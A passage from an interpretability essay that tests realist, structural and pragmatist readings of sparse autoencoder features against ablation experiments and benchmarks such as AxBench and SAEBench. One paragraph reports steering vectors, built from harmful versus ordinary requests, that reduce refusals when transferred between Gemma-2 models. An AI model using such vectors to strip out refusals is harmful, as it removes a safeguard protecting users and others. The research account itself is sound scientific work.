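This seems to count against the idea that different seeds divide a shared subspace in different ways, but the second SAE probably had the necessary directions. The activations of these networks have 768 entries, and several thousand learned directions almost certainly span the whole space. On any single patch, however, only the active features contribute, and ridge regression has to use the same weights for every patch. The regression therefore fails if the second SAE's features are active on different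 patches or in different proportions.

The two dictionaries for one plane show that this can happen even when the shared subspace is perfect. Dictionary $A$ had directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, dictionary $B$ had directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees, and each could rebuild every point. Suppose the points lie evenly around a circle, the network passes the plane to its output unchanged, and we ablate the first feature of $A$. The best fixed weights for $B$'s features, 0.48, 0.05 and 0.48, leave an output error of 0.64.

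For example, dictionary $A$ represents the point at 60 degrees as $\mathbf{a}_1 + \mathbf{a}_2$, so the ablation subtracts (1, 0). In $B$, only $\mathbf{b}_1$ is active there, so any weighted sum of active features is a multiple of (0.5, 0.87) and cannot equal (1, 0). But removing the whole plane has the same effect with either dictionary.

All of Li's replacements were sums of features' contributions, and none removed a subspace, so the result is evidence against linear translation between dictionaries but not against a shared subspace. A nonlinear translation might still succeed. To support any reading, it would have to be simpler than reconstructing the activation with one SAE and encoding it with the other, which works for any two accurate SAEs.

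The result doesn't favour the structural reading over realism either. A realist can say that the network has the feature and the second SAE missed it. The second SAE would then represent the same inputs with features that are active for other reasons, and ridge regression would fail just as it did.

### What could change the result

The dictionaries may have caused many of the failures. In the dictionary for DINOv2's layer 6, 552 features (9%) were active at a time. Proofs that sparse features have a unique solution assume that few features are active on each input, so there is little reason to expect these SAEs to agree. The settings also differ in layer and network, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of density. Li's development setting allows one cleaner comparison. On layer 11 of DINOv2, 41% of pairs passed with 6,144 features and 70% with 3,072.

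Training on more images might also raise the share of pairs that pass. Each SAE learned from only 4,000 images, and for DINOv2, training used each of about a million activations roughly 80 times. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs on a language model shared many more features with a reference run as their training data grew.

All the SAEs used the standard design with a sparsity penalty, and Li only removed features. Strengthening a feature, or inserting it on inputs where it is normally absent, could give different results.

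### Counterparts in language models

The nearest equivalent for language models is an anonymous 2026 benchmark that Gerasimov and colleagues cite without giving its results. To evaluate ways of matching features across seeds, it ablates features and substitutes one for another.

In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) ran a substitution test across layers instead of seeds. They replaced features in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B with their matches from another layer and measured how well the model still predicted text. This test was not very sensitive. For neighbouring layers of Gemma, a language model judged 59% of the pairs found by their method to be similar in meaning, compared with 20% for a cosine-based method, but the prediction loss after substitution was nearly identical (2.7478 for their method and 2.7477 for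 the cosine-based one). The output test avoids this problem by dividing the error by the size of the original effect.

Because of that division, the test counts a feature with a tiny effect as much as one with a large effect. In language models, the features that differ between seeds may mostly have tiny effects. Suvorikova and colleagues compared the activity of features across seeds in GPT-2, Pythia-160M and a small model trained on children's stories, and ranked the features by their average squared strength. The strongest features, which made up half of the total, accounted for 16% to 29% of the disagreement between seeds, while the weakest, which made up a tenth, accounted for 28% to 40%. This agrees with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that removing unstable features from GPT-2 hardly affects its predictions. A realist could accept many failures among features with tiny effects, but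 not among features the model depends on.

A feature can also recur without affecting the behaviour that researchers want to explain. *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, by Fujisawa and Kondo, compares the language model Qwen3-4B with a version fine-tuned on mathematics. Features specific to one of the two models recurred across seeds, but ablating them had no detectable task-specific effect beyond that of a random change of the same size. An experiment that carries an intervention from one decomposition to another must therefore first show that the original intervention affects the behaviour.

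### Steering vectors in a larger model

Interventions can also carry over between networks. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, proposed that an affine map connects the activations of models with similar designs and training data. For Gemma-2 2B and the larger Gemma-2 9B, the map would be

$$\mathbf{h}^{\text{9B}} \approx A\,\mathbf{h}^{\text{2B}} + \mathbf{p}$$

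They fitted the matrix $A$ and the offset $\mathbf{p}$ on the two models' activations for the same text, using ten million tokens for the base models. To test the map, they made steering vectors, directions that push a model towards some behaviour when added to its activations. Each vector was the difference between the small model's average activations on two sets of prompts. They then applied the map to each vector and added the result to the large model's activations.

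Bello and colleagues transferred a vector computed from the contrast between ordinary and harmful requests. It reduced refusals about as well as a vector computed in the receiving model, in both directions between the two model sizes. They also used multiple-choice questions about behaviour, such as whether the model would want to work unobserved. On most of these tasks, the transferred vectors shifted the large model's answers in much the same way as its own vectors did.

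In these tests, an effect carried over without anyone matching a single feature. The structural reading predicts this, but a realist would expect it too. Bello and colleagues themselves explain it in realist terms, proposing that both models draw on a universal set of features and that each projects them into its own space. If so, a map fitted to whole activations would carry the features along with everything else. The result doesn't support the bolder structural claim either, because an affine map can stretch some directions more than others and so change distances and angles.

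Their direct evidence for universal features is weak. They took the 16,384 feature directions of an SAE for each model and looked for a linear map from one list to the other, pairing features by their position in the list. The remaining error was about 114, which they considered low. If each direction has length one, as is usual, the whole list has a norm of $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$. The larger model's directions have 3,584 entries each, so a least-squares fit between two unrelated lists would leave an error of about

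$$128\sqrt{1 - \frac{3{,}584}{16{,}384}} \approx 113$$

The reported error is therefore what we would expect by chance, which isn't surprising, since SAEs number their features arbitrarily. Random matrices gave much larger errors, but that would happen anyway if their rows had norms greater than one.

Another of their experiments did use individual features. They chose the small model's SAE features for capital letters, dogs and French, and fitted a map from the strengths of all its features directly to the large model's activations. Steering with the mapped features worked better than steering with mapped activations. This shows that the activity of a small model's feature can help locate a useful direction in the large model. The large model may still have no feature of its own there, because a regression will assign some direction to anything whose activity correlates with talk of dogs.

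Affine maps don't always work. Bello and colleagues note that these maps had mixed or negative results in concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues, who mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder to transfer steering vectors. Oozeer and colleagues also fitted their maps on the same data they used to derive the steering vectors, while Bello and colleagues used general text. Either the models or the data could explain the difference in results.

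### A test with a shared subspace

A more decisive experiment would use one middle layer of a language model, so that many layers follow the intervention, and SAEs trained with several seeds. Researchers would sample features whose ablation clearly affects the output, then make four kinds of change:

- **Single feature.** Ablate one feature of the first SAE.
- **Partner.** Ablate its partner in the second SAE.
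- **Shared subspace.** Find the small group of features that tend to be active together with the first feature, and remove everything in the activation that lies in the subspace they span. Do the same with the corresponding group from the second SAE.
- **Random subspace.** Remove a random subspace that has the same number of dimensions and contains a similar share of the activations' variance.

Experimenters would choose the groups on separate text before measuring any effects. The subspaces should have only a few dimensions out of several thousand, since large ones overlap by chance. Experimenters would compare the output error of the single feature with that of its partner, and the error of one SAE's subspace with that of the other's. They would not compare a single feature with a subspace, because removing more of an activation usually changes the output more.

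| Comparison | Realism about individual features | Perspectival | Structural | Strong pragmatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature and partner, different seeds | Same effect | Same effect, apart from noise | Effects may differ | No reason to expect the same effect |
| Feature and partner, different methods | Same effect if both methods are good | Effects differ as the methods' assumptions imply, with a simple translation | Effects may differ | No reason to expect the same effect |
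| Subspaces from two seeds | Same effect, because the same features span them | Same effect, for the same reason | Same effect, even where no features match | No reason to expect the same effect |

The most informative cases would be groups that strongly affect the output but contain no matching features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the output error is 0.9 between features and their partners but 0.1 between the two subspaces, and that removing a random subspace changes the output only a twentieth as much. This would favour the structural reading over the other three. If nearly all the features that affect the output passed with their partners, that would favour realism and the perspectival reading over the structural one. The comparison between methods could then help decide between realism and the perspectival reading.

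If neither the features nor the subspaces had the same effects, strong pragmatism would become more plausible relative to the other readings, although a realist could still attribute this to flaws in the SAEs. If random subspaces had effects similar to those of the chosen ones, we would learn nothing about either SAE from the experiment.

Even a subspace that passes could contain special directions that both SAEs had missed. To look for them, researchers could remove one direction at a time from the subspace, at many angles, and plot the effect on the output against the angle. Sharp peaks at a few angles would favour realism about individual features, while an effect that varied smoothly would support the structural reading.

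## Testing whether the best decomposition depends on the task

Strong pragmatism is the claim that no decomposition is best across unrelated tasks. Researchers can test it by scoring several methods on several tasks and checking whether the ranking changes from task to task. A change supports the claim only if it has no simpler cause, such as noisy scores or one method having labelled examples that another lacked. The ranking might also change because some tasks need more detail than others, which a realist accepts. A stable ranking would count against strong pragmatism, but only for the methods and tasks tried.

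### Detection and steering in AxBench

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods on two tasks, using the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took 500 concepts per layer from existing labels of SAE features and had a language model write texts containing each concept. The training set for each concept had 144 examples, half with the concept and half without.

In the detection task, a method must tell whether a new text contains the concept. The score is the chance that it ranks a text with the concept above one without, so guessing gives 0.5. In the steering task, a method must make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model judges each answer and gives it 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is

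$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

and is zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the user's question therefore scores nothing.

The table gives average scores over two layers of each model:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (telling the model what to do) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | Not tested | 0.615 |
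| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature whose label supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best separates the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear classifier, or probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

SAEs did worse than a simple difference of averages on both tasks. Poor labels explain much of their low detection score, since choosing the feature with training examples raised it from 0.695 to 0.917. The detection task was easy, since a classifier that only counted words, without using the network's activations, scored 0.914.

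The ranking of methods changes with the task. The linear classifier detected concepts much better than the labelled SAE feature but steered worse. At three of the four layers, however, a third method, ReFT-r1, had the highest detection score of all and the highest steering score of any method that uses one direction per concept. At the fourth, layer 31 of the larger model, the classifier was better at detection (0.942 against 0.869) and ReFT-r1 was better at steering (0.401 against 0.099).

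A realist can explain even that reversal. Suppose an activation is $s\,(1,0) + n\,(1,1)$, where $s$ is the strength of the concept and $n$ the strength of something unrelated. To read off $s$, one subtracts the second entry from the first, so the best detector is the direction $(1,-1)$. But the network represents the concept with $(1,0)$. Steering with the detector goes wrong because

$$(1,-1) = 2\,(1,0) - (1,1)$$

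which adds the concept and also removes the unrelated thing. Here a single true decomposition has one best direction for detection and another for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, make a similar distinction between an SAE's encoder, which detects a feature, and its decoder, whose directions they take to represent it.

### Better ways to choose SAE features

Replies to AxBench (January 2025) have mostly blamed the choice of features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) strengthened each feature while the model continued a neutral phrase, and measured how much this raised the probability of the words the feature's direction favours. They found that features with a large effect rarely responded to those words in the input. For example, a feature active on the word "primary" steered badly, and at high strength made the model repeat "school"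 over and over.

Arad and colleagues kept only features with a large effect on the output, which raised the SAE's AxBench score on Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. ReFT-r1 had scored 0.630 and 0.401 at those layers. But the filter also removes concepts whose features fail it, so the SAE average no longer covers the same concepts as the averages for other methods. Even the unfiltered score at layer 31 was 0.387, compared with 0.140 in the original study. That difference is unexplained and three times as large as the filter's gain at that layer, so small differences between papers mean little.

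Jørgensen and Hansen instead started from labelled data, matching features to the tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For several sites, the best-matched features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. This comparison also favours SAEs, because it used only concepts for which the SAE had a good feature. Features chosen only for what they detect steered nearly as well as those that had also passed a test of their effect on the output. This fits poorly with Arad and colleagues' finding that the features that detect a concept are rarely the ones that affect the output.

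On narrower tasks, SAE steering can do better than prompting. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, combined many features to make a model ask a particular type of question, such as one about causes or alternatives. On Gemma-2-9B, this beat written instructions for five of seven types, although the reported score is the best over many steering strengths. LoRA has improved too. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), it scores 0.914 on AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-2B, compared with about 0.64 in the original study. SAEs are much better at steering than AxBench first suggested, but prompting and fine-tuning still lead on its general test.

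Arad and colleagues' filter achieved its gains by selecting different features from the same dictionaries. If one feature is best for detecting a concept and another for steering towards it, a single dictionary can supply both, so the result doesn't support strong pragmatism about decompositions.

### SAEBench

Most methods in AxBench find a direction for one concept at a time. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, compared whole dictionaries, which is closer to what strong pragmatism is about. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features, and scored them on eight metrics:

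- **Loss recovered:** how well the model predicts text from the rebuilt activations.
- **Automated interpretability:** how well a language model can predict a feature's activity from a written description.
- **Sparse probing:** how well one or a few features identify a labelled concept.
- **Absorption:** how often narrower features take over from a general one.
- **RAVEL:** whether changing some features can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.
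- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR):** whether removing a few features stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP):** whether removing the features for one class harms only the classifier for that class.
- **Unlearning:** whether suppressing features removes dangerous biological knowledge and leaves other knowledge intact.

With 40 to 200 features active at a time, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five metrics (sparse probing, absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP) but recovered less of the loss than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. With more than 200 active features, Matryoshka SAEs were often no longer the best. In that range, the standard SAE was the worst at recovering the loss but the best at identifying a concept with a single feature.

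The best dictionary size and the best number of active features also varied:

| Metric | Effect of a larger dictionary | Effect of more active features |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Better | Better |
| Automated interpretability | Better | Often worse |
| Absorption | Worse, but only slightly for Matryoshka | Better |
| SCR | Worse for most designs, better for Matryoshka | Best at a moderate number |
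| Sparse probing | Little difference | Best at a moderate number |

These results look like what strong pragmatism predicts, but easier labels and differences in detail could explain several of the reversals. The contrast between BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs is harder to explain this way, because it holds when both use similar numbers of active features. A realist could still deny that rebuilding activations tests whether the parts are right.

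### Noise in the rankings

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checks six of SAEBench's evaluations and advises researchers to stop using two of them, SCR and TPP. With a limit of 500 removed features, both metrics gave SAEs lower scores the longer they trained. On synthetic data, SCR ranked a dictionary made of the true features below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. SCR and TPP are two of the five metrics that favoured Matryoshka SAEs, so their results are weak evidence for those SAEs.

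Chanin also compared how different metrics ranked the same SAEs, leaving out the noisiest ones. For four very different SAEs, the average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44. For four variants of the Matryoshka design it was 0.08, so the rankings were almost unrelated. On several metrics, a different SAE ranked first for each of three training seeds.

Low correlations like these need not mean that the best SAE depends on the task. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the shares of the variation in two metrics' scores that reflect real differences between SAEs, then as a rough guide

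$$\rho_{\text{observed}} \approx \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

Two metrics that would correlate perfectly without noise will show a correlation of only about 0.5 if half the variation in each is noise. To show that the ranking of two designs reverses between tasks, researchers need several training runs of each design and a difference on both tasks that is larger than the variation between runs.

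### SAE features against plain classifiers

If an SAE's features are the variables a network uses, a classifier built from a few of them should have an advantage when data are scarce or misleading. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. They compared classifiers that used up to 128 SAE features with ones that used the activations directly.

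To avoid crediting SAEs with lucky wins, the study simulated a researcher who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data and applies it to new data. It measured whether adding SAE classifiers to the researcher's options improved the final result. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and having the option made the average result slightly worse. There was also no average gain with few examples or unbalanced classes. In direct comparisons, SAE classifiers did worse than plain ones when some training labels were wrong, and often when the test texts differed from the training texts.

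A single SAE feature identified English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 when the researchers translated the phrase into French. The feature had seemed to represent a kind of room, but it was much more specific to the English words.

Methods that start from labels also tend to do better elsewhere. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) reports that on another benchmark, MIB, a supervised method was better than SAE features at locating the variables on which a network's computation depends. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) studied a network that predicts protein structure. Plain classifiers recognised structural elements such as helices better than the best single SAE feature did, and also steered more reliably. A classifier using all the SAE's features did almost as well as one using the activations,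 so the SAE had kept the information but spread it over many features.

The ranking is fairly stable, which counts against strong pragmatism for tasks where labels exist. It doesn't favour realism about SAE features, because the highest-ranked methods were given the concepts in advance. SAEs have a clearer use when nobody knows the concept beforehand. In related work on the protein network, they revealed features missing from a standard database, including one for a motif in certain enzymes. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that exposed wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset, although a plain classifier could find them too. If SAEs are better for discovery and supervised methods for everything else, the ranking depends on the task, but the difference in available labels is enough to explain that dependence.

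### Choosing a dictionary size for each task

Leask and colleagues advise choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. This advice is pragmatist in the weak sense, since a realist could follow it too. It would support strong pragmatism only if the best size changed between tasks for reasons other than the level of detail each task needs and the faults of particular SAEs.

The benchmarks support the advice for most SAE designs, since larger dictionaries in SAEBench were easier to interpret but had more absorption. This trade-off nearly disappears for Matryoshka SAEs, which suggests that it comes largely from the training objective. SAEBench also trained dictionaries of every size on the same amount of text, and larger ones may need more text. In Kantamneni and colleagues' classifiers, dictionary size mattered little between 16,000 and a million features, while allowing more active features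 helped. A researcher choosing an SAE for classification would do better to focus on the number of active features than on dictionary size.

### From usefulness to fit

A realist can accept usefulness as a test and then ask what explains it. Suppose a dictionary trained only to reconstruct activations turned out to be the best one for detecting concepts, steering, editing facts and finding errors in datasets. The realist can apply the no-miracles argument here too, and conclude that the dictionary works well for all four tasks because its features correspond to variables the network uses. The argument is stronger when the tasks have less in common.

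The pragmatist replies that a useful tool can misdescribe its object. Navigators can find their position by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth, although no such sphere exists. A realist will answer that the method works because it gets the directions of the stars right, and that it would fail at any task that depended on their distances. Likewise, a feature's success at a task supports only the claims on which the task depends. Detecting a concept shows that the feature's activity carries information about it, and if the feature can be used to steer the network, its direction affects the output, but neither result requires the feature to be one of the network's own units.

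Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well an SAE must fit a model to be useful. They trained SAEs whose feature directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions, and compared them with ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones, 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72, and 0.73 on editing facts with RAVEL, compared with 0.72. If dictionaries that fit badly score almost as well as those that may fit well, a high score has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is only weak evidence of good fit.

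However, the restricted features were not entirely random. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random starting direction is almost perpendicular to any given true feature. A feature that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a cosine of up to about 0.6 with the true feature, which is far above chance. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score for one design fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6, so some fit seems to help with editing. The RAVEL test also uses thousands of examples to learn which features to change, so part of the success may come from this selection step rather than the dictionary.

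### Useful without agreement, and agreement without use

The restricted SAEs come close to the case a pragmatist needs, in which features are useful but fail tests of agreement. Suppose two of these SAEs have different random starts, and training moves one feature in each as far as the restriction allows towards the same true direction. If each feature ends up with a cosine of 0.6 with that direction, and the remaining parts of the two features are unrelated, their cosine with each other is about $0.6^2 = 0.36$. They would not count as a match, although both might be useful. They could still agree in other ways, such as by being active on the same inputs.

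A full test would measure how well each feature in one dictionary agrees with other runs and methods, and how useful it is on a range of unrelated tasks. Agreement would include direction, activity, the effect of ablation, and whether groups of features share a subspace. Researchers would need to compare features that are active equally often, since common features are more likely both to recur and to match the concepts people choose to test. If the most useful features failed all these tests of agreement, the realist's explanation of their usefulness would be hard to defend. The realist could say that the other runs had missed them, but this would become less plausible with each additional run that lacked them. If only the subspaces agreed, a structuralist could explain the usefulness, but a realist about individual features could not.

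The opposite case is a feature that passes every test of agreement but serves no task. Fujisawa and Kondo's crosscoder features are a partial example, because they recurred across seeds but had no detectable task-specific effect. A realist would count such features as part of the network, while a pragmatist has no reason to accept them. Their existence alone doesn't decide between the two views, because someone may later find a use for them, as might happen with an unlabelled motif in a protein.

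The two sides can make different predictions about which unused features will later prove useful. To test these predictions, researchers could fix a dictionary, select its features with no known use, and rank them by how closely they match features from other runs and methods. They would then collect new tasks without looking at the features. If a feature's fit to the network explains its usefulness, the closely matched features should prove useful more often than equally common features without close matches. The matches should make no difference if usefulness depends only on how well a feature suits a task.
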